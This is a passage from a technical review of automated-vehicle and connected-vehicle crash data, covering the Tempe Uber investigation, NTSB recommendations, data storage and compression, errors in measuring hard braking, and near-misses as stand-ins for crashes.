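| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and again treated her as an object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. The SUV slowed slightly only because it had planned a right turn at the next junction.

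The speeds recorded in the log can be used to estimate when the car could still have stopped. By a rough calculation, the SUV was about 163 feet away when the lidar data first led the software to class her as a bicycle. Within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it needed about 137 feet to stop. A correct prediction at that point might have prevented the crash, though the margin was only about 0.4 seconds and the calculation ignores any delay in the brakes.

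At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 73 feet away, too close to stop within those limits. Uber had designed the software to wait one second in such an emergency because it feared false alarms would cause needless violent braking. It had also ruled out hard braking that would only make a collision less severe. Tempe police judged that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard after a 0.3-second delay would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision.

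Volvo used the recorded videos to simulate its own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. In the simulation, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these are best-case results.

The recordings can also be checked against each other. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the forward-facing video. The woman appears in that video only about two seconds before impact, but this is weak evidence that nobody could have seen her sooner. The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's data contained no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that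 she had been streaming a television programme. In the inward-facing video, the operator looks down for five of the last six seconds.

Uber supplied most of this evidence, so investigators needed an independent check. The Volvo's own control modules had saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and their record of the vehicle's motion matched Uber's. Investigators could not independently check the object classes and planned paths, because only Uber's system had recorded them.

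The legal recorders would have provided much less. A five-second EDR, if the impact had triggered it, would have started just after the radar's first detection and shown the car slowing gently from 45 to 39 mph. A 20-second EDR would have covered the whole approach, but neither EDR would have recorded data on the woman or the automation. A DSSAD would have shown that the software was driving until the operator touched the wheel. Because its clock is accurate only to a second, it might have recorded the same time for the operator's takeover and the collision.

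Even a full log does not show every cause of a crash. NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. NTSB also relied on interviews and company records to reach these conclusions.

### The Board's recommendations and the replies

The NTSB had already asked for standard data before the Tempe crash. In May 2016, a Tesla using its Level 2 system, Autopilot, hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Clamann and colleagues report that the car had no EDR and that no commercial tool could read its data. Tesla's engineers had to extract the data and provided 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash.

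In 2017 the Board made three recommendations on data, which NHTSA (2018) sets out along with its replies:

| Recommendation | What the Board asked for | NHTSA's reply in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash, including who had control and how often and how long the system acted | It had asked SAE to help develop standards; until then, companies should follow voluntary guidance |
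| H-17-39 | Use those definitions as a benchmark for new vehicles, with data readily available to NTSB and NHTSA | It would continue to work with SAE; its guidance already encouraged companies to record and share crash data |
| H-17-40 | Define a standard reporting format, and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the automation on | It would investigate whether a standard format was needed |

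SAE's J3197 partly answers the first request, but it covers only Levels 3 to 5, and the Williston car had a Level 2 system. The Standing General Order of 2021 partly answers the third request by requiring crash reports, but it does not require mileage. The Board again called for standard data in NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

The problem came up again in two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles. The recordings contained no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact, according to NTSB (2026). Ford also had no mechanism for learning of such crashes. A manufacturer cannot report a crash it does not know about, so the gap affects NHTSA's crash database as well as individual investigations.

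NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* recommends that NHTSA amend Part 563 so that new cars with Level 2 systems record whether each system was available, whether it was engaged or had refused to activate, what alerts it gave and what faults it had (H-26-3). Another recommendation, H-26-2, would require these cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of reportable crashes. The Board blamed inaction by NHTSA and the transport department for inconsistent data that hinder crash investigations. NHTSA's EDR rule of May 2026 changed only the timetable and related reporting. It came seven weeks after the Board's report but was not a reply to it, because NHTSA had proposed the rule the previous November.

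### What police investigators can use

Two studies for the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety, a federally funded university research centre, examined what vehicle sensors could add to police investigations and whether officers were ready to use them. To test the sensors, Khattak and colleagues simulated two typical collisions: a car hitting an automated vehicle that had stopped for a pedestrian, and a car hitting the rear side of an automated vehicle at an intersection. The sensor data included the other vehicle's path and speed, which an EDR does not record. The data also showed that the human driver did not brake, and the lidar located the approaching car a second before the rear camera did.

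The lidar's one-second lead is weak evidence about real vehicles. The researchers set the simulated lidar's range at 50 metres and the camera's detection range at about 10, so the lidar was almost certain to detect the car first. The simulation also left out physical effects such as the scattering of light. The finding about braking is more useful, because it depends only on tracking the other car's speed, which real automated vehicles do routinely.

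Officers already find the simpler event data recorders (EDRs) hard to use. Clamann and colleagues report that the most widely used tool can read data from 88 percent of vehicles, and some manufacturers use their own tools. A full kit costs about $30,000, plus $3,000 a year. In North Carolina, where the crash form has 80 fields, troopers download EDR data only after severe crashes. A 2020 survey of officers in ten states drew 16 usable responses, too few to generalise from, but 40 percent of respondents asked for universal cables or a single system.

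The later survey by Khattak and colleagues covered 61 crash investigators in Tennessee, though not all of them answered every question. Of the 51 who answered a question about EDR data, 46 had used it. Only 7 of 43 said their organisation had offered training in using automated-vehicle sensor data, and 14 said it had no plans to. None of the 49 who answered a question about in-vehicle lidar had used it in an investigation. Nine in ten respondents were crash reconstruction specialists, so ordinary patrol officers are probably even less prepared.

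When the researchers asked which sources would be most helpful, 48 of 51 respondents chose cameras and 26 chose lidar. Officers know cameras well, and a jury can understand a video more easily than a lidar point cloud. But the Tempe footage made the road look darker than it was, so an officer who had only the video might have misjudged what the operator could see.

Respondents most often named access as a barrier (31 of 51), followed by budgets (29) and the lack of a standard format (23). Police usually need a warrant or the owner's consent to read the recorder in a wrecked car, and an automated vehicle's fuller log may be on a company's servers in another state. One respondent asked how to get a search warrant for data in California after a crash in Georgia.

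## How are vehicle data streams stored and turned into safety measures?

Calculating a street's hard-braking rate takes many steps. A car measures its speed many times a second, and software selects which readings to keep. Other programs then align the readings to a common clock, match them to a map, compare them with a threshold to identify hard braking, and divide the number of events by the miles driven. An error at any step can produce false events or cause real ones to be missed.

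### Recording on board

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Analysis of Storage Requirement for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much data an automated 2018 Lincoln MKZ produced on rural roads, city streets and highways, and compared the results with the sensor makers' specifications. The car produced 166.9 megabytes (MB) a second, or 14.4 terabytes (TB) over 24 hours of driving. If it were driven for an hour a day, as the average American drives, it would produce about 0.6 TB a day.

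| Source on the Lincoln | MB per second | Time to upload one hour of driving at 77.7 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Three lidars | 85.6 | 8.8 hours |
| Seven cameras, uncompressed | 81.1 | 8.4 hours |
| Internal network: wheel speed, brakes, throttle, turn signals | 0.22 | 1.3 minutes |
| Two satellite positioning receivers | 0.04 | 15 seconds |

Most safety measures rely on the last two rows, which make up about 0.15 percent of the total. Driverless taxis probably produce more data than the Lincoln did, because the Lincoln had no radar and its cameras took only five pictures a second. The lidars produced data at the same rate whatever the car's speed or surroundings, so a car waiting at an empty junction fills its disks as fast as one in heavy traffic.

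Research cars usually run the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes messages between programs and can log them in a "bag" file. MCAP is a newer log format for the same purpose. Both formats add each message to the end of the file, which suits replaying a whole drive. According to Wang, He and Shi (2025), in *AVS*, they are less suited to finding five seconds in a month of driving, and a file cannot be searched while the car is still writing it. Their alternative writes new data to a fast solid-state drive, moves older data to a cheaper hard disk when the car is idle, and keeps a small database that lists the sensor, time and location of each file.

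### Deciding what to keep

A common way to choose which data to keep is to combine a ring buffer with triggers. A ring buffer is a fixed block of memory in which new readings overwrite the oldest. When a trigger fires, the software copies the buffer to permanent storage, so the recording includes the seconds before the event. A buffer holding thirty seconds of everything the Lincoln recorded would take about 5 gigabytes (GB).

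*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the current data when any of its triggers is true, and records which triggers fired. Each trigger combines yes-or-no conditions, such as "a person is in view" and "the wipers are on", which the software checks as new data arrive. An engineer can request a type of scene in ordinary language, and a language model translates the request into conditions.

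*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rule-based triggers, which apply a threshold to a raw signal as an event data recorder does, from semantic triggers, which respond to what the software recognises. Error-based triggers respond to a mismatch between expected and actual behaviour. For example, Tesla's shadow mode records when the driver's path differs from the one the software predicted (*Behavior Forests*, 2024).

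Each method misses some events. A semantic trigger set to save scenes with pedestrians will miss a pedestrian the software failed to recognise. Shadow mode might catch that case if the driver swerves, but a driverless car has no driver to compare the software with.

Storage can still run out. *The Smart Black Box* (2019) proposes giving each recording a value, based partly on how rare its events are, and keeping the most valuable ones. Compression also helps, and researchers have tried several methods:

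- Thinning. Wang, He and Shi divided the space around the car into 20-centimetre cubes and kept one lidar point per cube. The files shrank to about a quarter of their size, and software could still work out the car's own path as accurately as before. That is weak evidence that an investigator could still make out a distant pedestrian.
- Dropping near-duplicates. The same system reduces each picture to a 64-bit fingerprint and discards the picture if its fingerprint differs from the previous one by only a few bits. This saves space at red lights, but a small figure moving in the background may hardly change the fingerprint.
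- Storing differences. Khalid, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Been There, Scanned That*, compare each lidar scan with an earlier scan of the same place and store only the points that have appeared or disappeared. On two months of data, this made the scans 210 times smaller, with an error of less than 15 centimetres. It works best for cars that repeat the same routes, as many robotaxis do.

### Upload and storage

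Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, measured upload speeds from a moving car in Minneapolis. The three big US networks averaged 47, 72 and 78 megabits a second. The Lincoln's full stream is about 1,335 megabits a second, 17 times the fastest network's average. Compression makes video manageable, at about 8 megabits a second per camera, but one 64-beam lidar needs 277. The network speeds are averages for a single car, and many cars uploading in the same area would have to share the network.

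Wi-Fi at the depot is faster but may still not keep up with the data a car collects. Khalid and colleagues estimate that a car with several lidars, such as Waymo's latest model with four, could collect 22 TB of lidar data in ten hours. Uploading it at 1.2 gigabits a second would take about 40 hours, and storing one car's data in the cloud would cost more than $10,000 a month. With their 210-fold compression, the upload would take about 12 minutes. Without it, uploading is practical only for selected clips and small data streams, such as speed and brake status.

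Commercial data from ordinary connected cars take up far less space than the Lincoln's. Hunter reports 11.3 billion waypoints for Indiana in January 2022, or about 4,200 a second. The Buffalo data that Zhang and colleagues used ran to 40 million rows and 6.7 GB a day, which is about 170 bytes a row, or about 490 GB over the 73 days. At that size per row, Indiana's waypoints for the month would fill about 1.9 TB, which the Lincoln would produce in a little over three hours.

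Companies often receive vehicle data streams with software like Apache Kafka, which appends messages to ordered logs that other programs can read at their own pace. Sending all of a journey's data points to the same log keeps them in order of arrival. But a car that loses coverage may send its points several minutes late, so a program that calculates braking has to sort them by the time they were recorded.

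Analysts prefer columnar files for long-term storage. Buffalo's data came as Parquet files, 20 to 40 for each hour. Parquet stores all the speeds together, then all the timestamps, and so on, whereas a spreadsheet-style text file stores one row at a time. Grouping similar values makes the data compress well, and a program that uses only journey, time and speed can skip the other 12 of Buffalo's 15 columns.

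### Clocks and maps

Readings from different sensors are useful together only if the sensors' clocks agree. On the Canadian research vehicle described in *Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research* (Marques de Araujo, Mounier and colleagues, 2026), one computer gets the time from a satellite receiver and passes it to the others over a local network, which can keep the clocks synchronized to within about a millisecond. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a car moves 3 centimetres in a millisecond. A clock error of a tenth of a second would shift its recorded position by 3 metres, enough to make a near miss look like a collision.

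The group also spent months tracing a fault to the cameras' USB 3.0 connections, which emitted radio noise that weakened the satellite signals. The computer recording the cameras crashed partway through some runs. The researchers recommend keeping a written log of every run, because later users would struggle to explain such gaps without one.

Data from different owners usually line up less precisely. Zhang and colleagues matched cars to a weather station that reported every ten minutes. An apparent two-hour shift between vehicle data and loop counts near Indianapolis suggests that errors of whole hours are also possible.

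The next step is to find which road each point belongs to. Zhang and colleagues drew a strip around the centre line of each freeway, using OpenStreetMap:

strip radius = (number of lanes × 12 feet) / 2

For three lanes the radius is 18 feet, so a position error of 20 feet could drop a car from the freeway data or assign a car on a parallel road to the freeway. More complex map-matching programs use the whole trip to choose the most likely sequence of connected roads, so one stray point does not shift the car to a parallel street and back.

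Checking every point against every road would take too long. With 40 million points a day and 10,000 road segments, it would require 400 billion comparisons a day. A spatial index avoids most of them by dividing the map into cells, such as the hexagons of Uber's H3 system, and comparing each point only with roads in its own and neighbouring cells. If that leaves ten roads per point, the daily total falls to 400 million.

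### How sampling and noise change the count

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for one second and then continues at 9 m/s. An analyst counts any deceleration above 3 m/s² as a hard-braking event. If the car reports its speed every three seconds, the two readings are 15 and 9, and the apparent deceleration is (15 − 9) / 3 = 2 m/s². The event disappears. The result also depends on when the readings fall:

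| Time between readings | Apparent peak if the braking falls within one interval | Apparent peak if two intervals split it evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| 1 second | 6 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 3 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 1.2 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |

Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because a driver who slows gently at 2 m/s² for three seconds produces the same two speed readings, 15 and 9 m/s. In Buffalo, cars reported every one to five seconds. If some makes report more often than others, their drivers would seem to brake hard more often even if everyone drove alike. Event records that the car itself creates avoid this.

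Frequent readings have the opposite weakness when they contain positions instead of speeds. Acceleration is the change in the change of position, so an analyst has to take differences twice, which magnifies every error. ITS JPO's *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM) I-395 Trajectories*, a US transport department data set drawn from video, has a point every 0.1 seconds, and one pixel equals 0.3 metres. Take a car moving at a steady 15 m/s, and suppose the raw video places it one pixel too far forward in one frame:

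- True positions: 0, 1.5 and 3.0 metres. Speeds: 15 and 15 m/s. Acceleration: 0.
- Measured positions: 0, 1.8 and 3.0 metres. Speeds: 18 and 12 m/s. Acceleration: (12 − 18) / 0.1 = −60 m/s².

That is about six times the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can reach by braking. An error of 1.5 centimetres would be enough to reach the 3 m/s² threshold. Even if the errors were random and typically only 4 millimetres, a car driving steadily for an hour would produce about 40 readings beyond that threshold.

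Analysts therefore smooth positions before looking for events. They often use a Kalman filter, which predicts each position from the car's previous motion and takes a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement. But heavy smoothing also makes real braking look weaker. For example, averaging acceleration over one second would turn half a second of braking at 6 m/s² into 3 m/s².

Acceleration can be calculated from wheel-sensor speeds with only one round of differences. The basic safety message rounds speed to 0.02 m/s, so at ten messages a second one rounding step changes the acceleration by only 0.2 m/s². *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (Li et al., 2022) describes a model that detects hard braking from a phone alone, trained with wheel speeds from cars connected to a phone during navigation. The model increased the number of road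 segments covered 26-fold. In five regions, the hard-braking rates from the phone and wheel-speed methods had correlations above 0.5. The paper presents this as a sign of no meaningful bias, but a correlation of 0.5 means that one rate accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

### From events to rates

A count of events needs a denominator that covers only the vehicles whose events could have been recorded. Li and colleagues divided hard-braking events on each segment by the distance driven by vehicles with detection switched on. Suppose 10,000 vehicles a day use a one-mile segment and 4 percent of them supply data. In 30 days, those vehicles drive 12,000 miles there. If they brake hard 24 times, the rate is 2 per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the mileage of all traffic would give 0.08 per 1,000 miles, one twenty-fifth of the correct rate.

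Police records cover crashes involving all vehicles, so Li and colleagues divided the number of crashes on each road segment by its total traffic, calculated as length times traffic volume times the number of years. They then matched both rates with the segment's road type, number of lanes, ramps and curves, and dropped segments without a known length or volume.

Aggregation also discards information. Zhang and colleagues reduced about 2.9 billion rows to 6.6 million, partly by keeping only freeway data and partly by averaging each car's speed over ten minutes. That suited a study of speeds in snow, but nobody could identify a one-second braking event from the averaged data.

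Triggered recordings have a more serious problem, because they don't show how far the vehicles drove. Suppose two fleets each send back 100 clips of hard braking near pedestrians, but one drove 10,000 miles and the other 50,000. The first fleet's rate is five times as high, but the clips alone wouldn't show the difference. To compute a rate, a company also has to record the miles in which no trigger fired. It also has to record which triggers were active, since a software update that adds a trigger also adds clips. These records would need little storage, because speed and position are a tiny share of the data and a mileage counter takes almost no space.

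Comparisons among the clips can also mislead. *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (2018) examines the same problem in crash data, which usually cover only crashes, and often only severe ones. If alcohol makes people drive faster and speed makes crashes worse, alcohol affects which crashes enter the data, which can bias even a comparison between drivers who caused a crash and drivers who did not. Clips triggered by hard braking could over-represent fast driving in the same way.

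Continuous recording captures ordinary driving as well as the events that triggers would select. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) instrumented volunteers' cars in six US locations, and *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes 34.5 million miles of its data. Software flagged possible crashes and near-crashes, people checked each one on video, and the researchers drew a sample of ordinary driving for comparison. They could also search the full record to count how often drivers met routine situations. A fleet that cannot store everything could get part of this benefit by saving random short clips along with the triggered ones.

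### Removing identities

A trajectory can identify a person even without a name or number plate. If journeys begin at the same driveway every morning, they probably belong to someone who lives there, even if the journey number changes each time. To protect privacy, data suppliers can cut off the start and end of each trip, blur times and places, or withhold data for any street with too few vehicles. All three methods remove data mainly from quiet residential streets, where crash records are already sparsest.

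Li and colleagues used differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals so that nobody can tell whether any one person's data are included. If each driver can add at most one event to a street's count, and the privacy setting ε is 0.5, the typical size of the noise is 1/ε:

published count = 40 true events + random noise of typical size 1 / 0.5 = 2, for example 40 − 3 = 37

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.5, any published number is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with a given driver's data included as with it left out. A smaller ε protects drivers more but adds more noise. An error of 2 or 3 matters little for a count of 40 but is larger than a count of 1, so analysts have to combine data from quiet streets or collect data for longer to get enough events.

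### Public trajectory collections

Outsiders can test these methods on public datasets, many of them made by filming roads. The Federal Highway Administration's Third Generation Simulation project collected data on people driving near vehicles with Level 1 to Level 3 automation. *Introduction to the Third Generation Simulation Dataset* (Ammourah, Beigi and colleagues, 2024) describes filming three highways and a university district in Chicago and Washington, typically for two hours at a time. In Chicago, a helicopter hovered over the road or followed the automated cars. In Washington, where flying was difficult, the researchers put cameras on overpasses and buildings.

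The I-395 set from Washington is 232 MB and covers half a kilometre of road. A car could get a new identity when it moved from one camera's view to the next, so the researchers matched the identities by hand and filled gaps with straight-line interpolation. This assumes constant speed, so any braking inside a gap is lost. *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM) Foggy Bottom Trajectories*, the set from the university district, is 350 MB and includes pedestrians, cyclists and scooters. Each set includes only one to three automated vehicles, too few to represent automated driving in general.

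I-24 MOTION, near Nashville, is much larger. *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes 276 cameras on 40 poles along 4.2 miles of interstate, which record each vehicle 25 times a second. Four hours of data take up about 70 GB and contain 100 million to 310 million points, or about 7,000 to 21,500 points a second. That is more than Indiana's entire connected fleet produces.

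The tracks often break, so one vehicle appears as several. Overpasses and tall trucks hide cars, and the tracking software sometimes loses them. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) also reports that a crash damaged equipment on one pole. Ji and colleagues therefore advise against using the raw tracks to study travel times or how one car follows another over a long distance. They instead offer smooth "virtual" trajectories calculated from the average speed of traffic at each place and moment. These suit studies of congestion and fuel use, but they cannot contain a near miss because no real car drove them. *So you think you can track?* (2023) provides 234 hours of video from the same road, with satellite positions for 270 vehicle runs, to help others measure tracking errors.

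Ammourah and colleagues note that most open datasets from automated vehicle companies are meant for training perception software and lack information needed to study nearby drivers, such as accurate distances or speeds. Waymo's open motion data consist of 20-second scenes that the company chose because they contain interactions between road users. Like triggered clips, they lack the record of total driving needed to calculate how often such events occur.

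Combining collections introduces further errors. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone*, list 19 trajectory sets from eight countries and have converted 12 to a common format. Sampling rates range from 2.5 readings a second at one American roundabout to 30 in some drone footage. Many sets omit a vehicle's heading or exact outline, which analysts need to measure the gap between two turning cars, so the conversion software infers them. In a check of 500 vehicles, the average speed error was below 0.3 m/s. That is small for a study of traffic flow, but an error that went from +0.3 to −0.3 m/s between readings a tenth of a second apart would make a car at constant speed appear to brake at 6 m/s².

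## Can near-misses in trajectory data stand in for crashes?

Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so if the two rise and fall together, engineers could find a dangerous junction or a faulty software release before anyone is hurt. In the 1980s the Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who counted conflicts between road users by eye. Sensors can now count conflicts across whole road networks, but researchers still disagree about how well the counts predict crashes.

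### Measuring a near-miss

Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. For a car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. The required deceleration is how hard the following car must brake, starting immediately, to match the other car's speed before the gap closes. For a car 8 metres behind another and closing at 6 m/s:

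time to collision = gap / closing speed = 8 / 6 = 1.33 seconds

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap) = 36 / 16 = 2.25 m/s²

Braking at 2.25 m/s² is moderate, but the driver has little time to start:

| Delay before braking | Gap left | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 m | 1.33 s | 2.25 m/s² |
| 0.5 seconds | 5 m | 0.83 s | 3.6 m/s² |
| 1 second | 2 m | 0.33 s | 9 m/s² |

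After a full second, the car would need nearly all the grip of a dry road. The basic formula also assumes that the car in front keeps its speed. If that car is braking at 2 m/s², the time to collision falls from 1.33 to 1.12 seconds. Researchers call the measure that accounts for this braking modified time to collision.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that analysts often count a conflict when time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds. That rule treats very different situations alike. A gap of 8 metres closing at 6 m/s and a gap of 26.7 metres closing at 20 m/s both give about 1.33 seconds, but the driver would have to brake at 2.25 m/s² in the first case and 7.5 m/s² in the second.

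Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it, so it suits encounters where paths cross. If a pedestrian clears the patch at 10.0 seconds and a car enters it at 11.2 seconds, the value is 1.2 seconds. Calculating it requires no prediction, but it can be measured only after the encounter is over, so it cannot trigger a warning. It can also fail to identify a near-miss in which the car stops just short of the pedestrian, because the car then enters the patch much later and the value is large.

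For vehicles that turn or cross, software can project each vehicle's outline forward and find when they first overlap. Salah and colleagues cite research in which the simpler straight-line calculation differed from this method by about 20 percent, even for times below 1.5 seconds. After reviewing 56 sources, they concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere.

Hard braking is easier to record than conflicts because a car can detect it from its own speed, without tracking other vehicles. However, the two don't always occur together. The driver in the example could brake at once at 2.25 m/s² and never reach a threshold of 3 m/s², while another driver could exceed it at a yellow light with no other car nearby. Thresholds also differ between data sets, and the 2025 report *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data to Screen Network for Hard-Braking and Hard-Acceleration Events* warns that they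 have changed over time. A rise in hard braking from one year to the next may therefore come from a change in the supplier's threshold.

### From near-misses to an expected number of crashes

Near-miss counts have to be converted into an estimate of crashes. One way is to use a fixed ratio, such as the 147 hard-braking events per work-zone crash that the same 2025 report cites, but a ratio from one place may not hold in another. Extreme value theory avoids a fixed ratio by using the pattern of severe near-misses to estimate how often one would end in a collision. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate floods larger than any on record.

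The "peaks over threshold" version works as follows:

1. Find the lowest time to collision in each encounter and put a minus sign in front of it, so that larger numbers are more dangerous and a crash is at 0.
2. Keep only the encounters beyond a threshold u, such as −1.5 seconds.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to how far those encounters go past the threshold. Its scale, σ, describes their spread, and its shape, ξ, describes how quickly the most extreme ones thin out.
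4. Calculate the probability that a near-miss beyond the threshold reaches 0:

R = (1 + ξ(0 − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

5. Multiply R by the number of such near-misses in a year.

Suppose u is −1.5, σ is 0.4 and ξ is −0.2. Then R = 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. A junction with 20 such near-misses a week has 1,040 a year, so the method predicts about one crash a year. The answer depends heavily on ξ, which analysts have to estimate from the few most severe events:

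| Shape, ξ | Chance that a near-miss becomes a crash | Predicted crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 in 250 | 4.2 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 66,000 | 0.02 |
| −0.30 | None | 0 |

The calculation assumes that near-misses are independent and that the hours observed are typical of the year. A subjective choice of threshold can also bias the result, as Liu (2025) warns in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*. The most important assumption is smoothness. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the behaviour must be smooth enough to extrapolate to levels that nobody observed. Crashes must therefore be extreme cases of the same pattern as near-misses, not a separate kind of event.

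Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, applied extreme value theory to right-angle collisions at 12 signalised intersections. Their estimates fell within the range implied by past crashes at seven of the 12. They observed each site for only eight hours, and a simulation suggested that three to six weeks would be needed to match the precision of four years of crash records.

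Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried the method on traffic at five junctions in Leeds, England, simulated with a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, the predictions fell within the 95 percent range of police-recorded crashes at all five junctions, compared with three when they pooled the hours.

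The agreement between predicted and recorded crashes is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the junctions had three crashes each in three years, which is compatible with anything from 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year, so a poor prediction could still count as a success. The published formula also appears to leave out step 5, the number of near-misses. At the junction with the most crashes, the pooled parameters give an R of about 0.35 percent. Even one near-miss beyond the threshold per hour would then mean about 30 crashes a year, but the study predicted 2.1 and police had recorded 2.7.

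### Two conditions for a valid substitute

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, proposed two conditions that near-misses must meet to stand in for crashes:

- Near-misses and crashes have the same or similar causes.
- The two are strongly associated in frequency across different settings.

They tested the conditions on the 100-Car Study, an early naturalistic driving study. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), which ran the study, counted 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents. A near-crash was an event in which someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits.

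The evidence on frequency was fairly strong. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with 23 percent more crashes. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes did not differ significantly by the driver's age or gender, the lighting or the weather, but it varied with traffic density, curves and the road surface.

Guo and colleagues could not test causes directly, so they compared the circumstances. They found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes. What the drivers did was very different, however:

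| Did the driver react? | Crashes | Near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 45 of 68 (66%) | 723 of 760 (95%) |
| Conflicts with the vehicle ahead | 5 of 14 (36%) | 377 of 377 (100%) |

Some of this difference comes from the definition, because a near-crash requires someone to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues argued that this difference does not matter for studying risk factors, such as drowsiness, because the reaction is an outcome and not a risk factor. Near-crashes worked reasonably well for that purpose. Adding them to the crashes made every risk estimate more precise but also lower, so they treated the combined estimates as lower bounds.

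The difference is a bigger problem for extreme value theory. Drivers who react have close calls of varying severity, but a driver who never looks up crashes without one. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, applied extreme value statistics to the same 100-Car data. They found a severe discrepancy between crashes in which the instrumented car struck the vehicle ahead and near-crashes in which it almost did.

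The larger SHRP 2 study later recorded 3,542 drivers on more than 5.5 million trips, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Risk Analysis Using Crash and Near-Crash Data Finds a 26 Percent Reduction*. Researchers selected 68 crashes and near-crashes and calculated the deceleration required in each. On average, a system that had to see the other vehicle needed to brake 2.95 m/s² harder than one that received a radio warning.

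*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, July 2026) reported on 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes that reviewers had rated by severity. It found near-crashes useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but left extreme crashes, where a substitute would most reduce the miles of driving data needed, to future research.

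### Hard braking in California and Virginia

In January 2026, Li and colleagues, from Google Research and several universities, tested the frequency condition on far more roads. They used hard-braking events from cars connected to Android Auto, Google's in-car software, while drivers were using navigation. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) gives the threshold as a deceleration of 3 m/s². The study's ten years of police reports contained 1.31 million crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 428,000 on about 65,500 in Virginia.

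The researchers fitted a negative binomial model, the type that the *Highway Safety Manual* uses for crash counts that vary more than chance alone would explain. In simplified form:

expected crashes = exposure × e^(b₀ + b₁ × log(hard-braking rate) + road features)

With natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate multiplies expected crashes by 2^b₁ if road features such as lanes and ramps stay the same.

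| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on log hard-braking rate, b₁ | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Extra crashes with twice the hard-braking rate | 17% | 1.4% |
| Extra crashes with ten times the rate | 70% | 4.7% |
| Extra crashes on a segment with a ramp | 68% | 246% |

Both associations are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments even a tiny effect can be significant. In Virginia, hard braking would help an engineer choose between two otherwise similar roads, but in California it would barely help once the engineer knew the type of road and whether it had a ramp.

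Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, infrastructure and driving habits may explain the gap between the states. Another possibility, given the ramp coefficients, is that the ramp term in California accounts for much of the risk that hard braking would otherwise have indicated, because cars often brake hard where others merge. Random error could also contribute, because one month of braking on a quiet road is a noisy measure and noise in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient towards zero.

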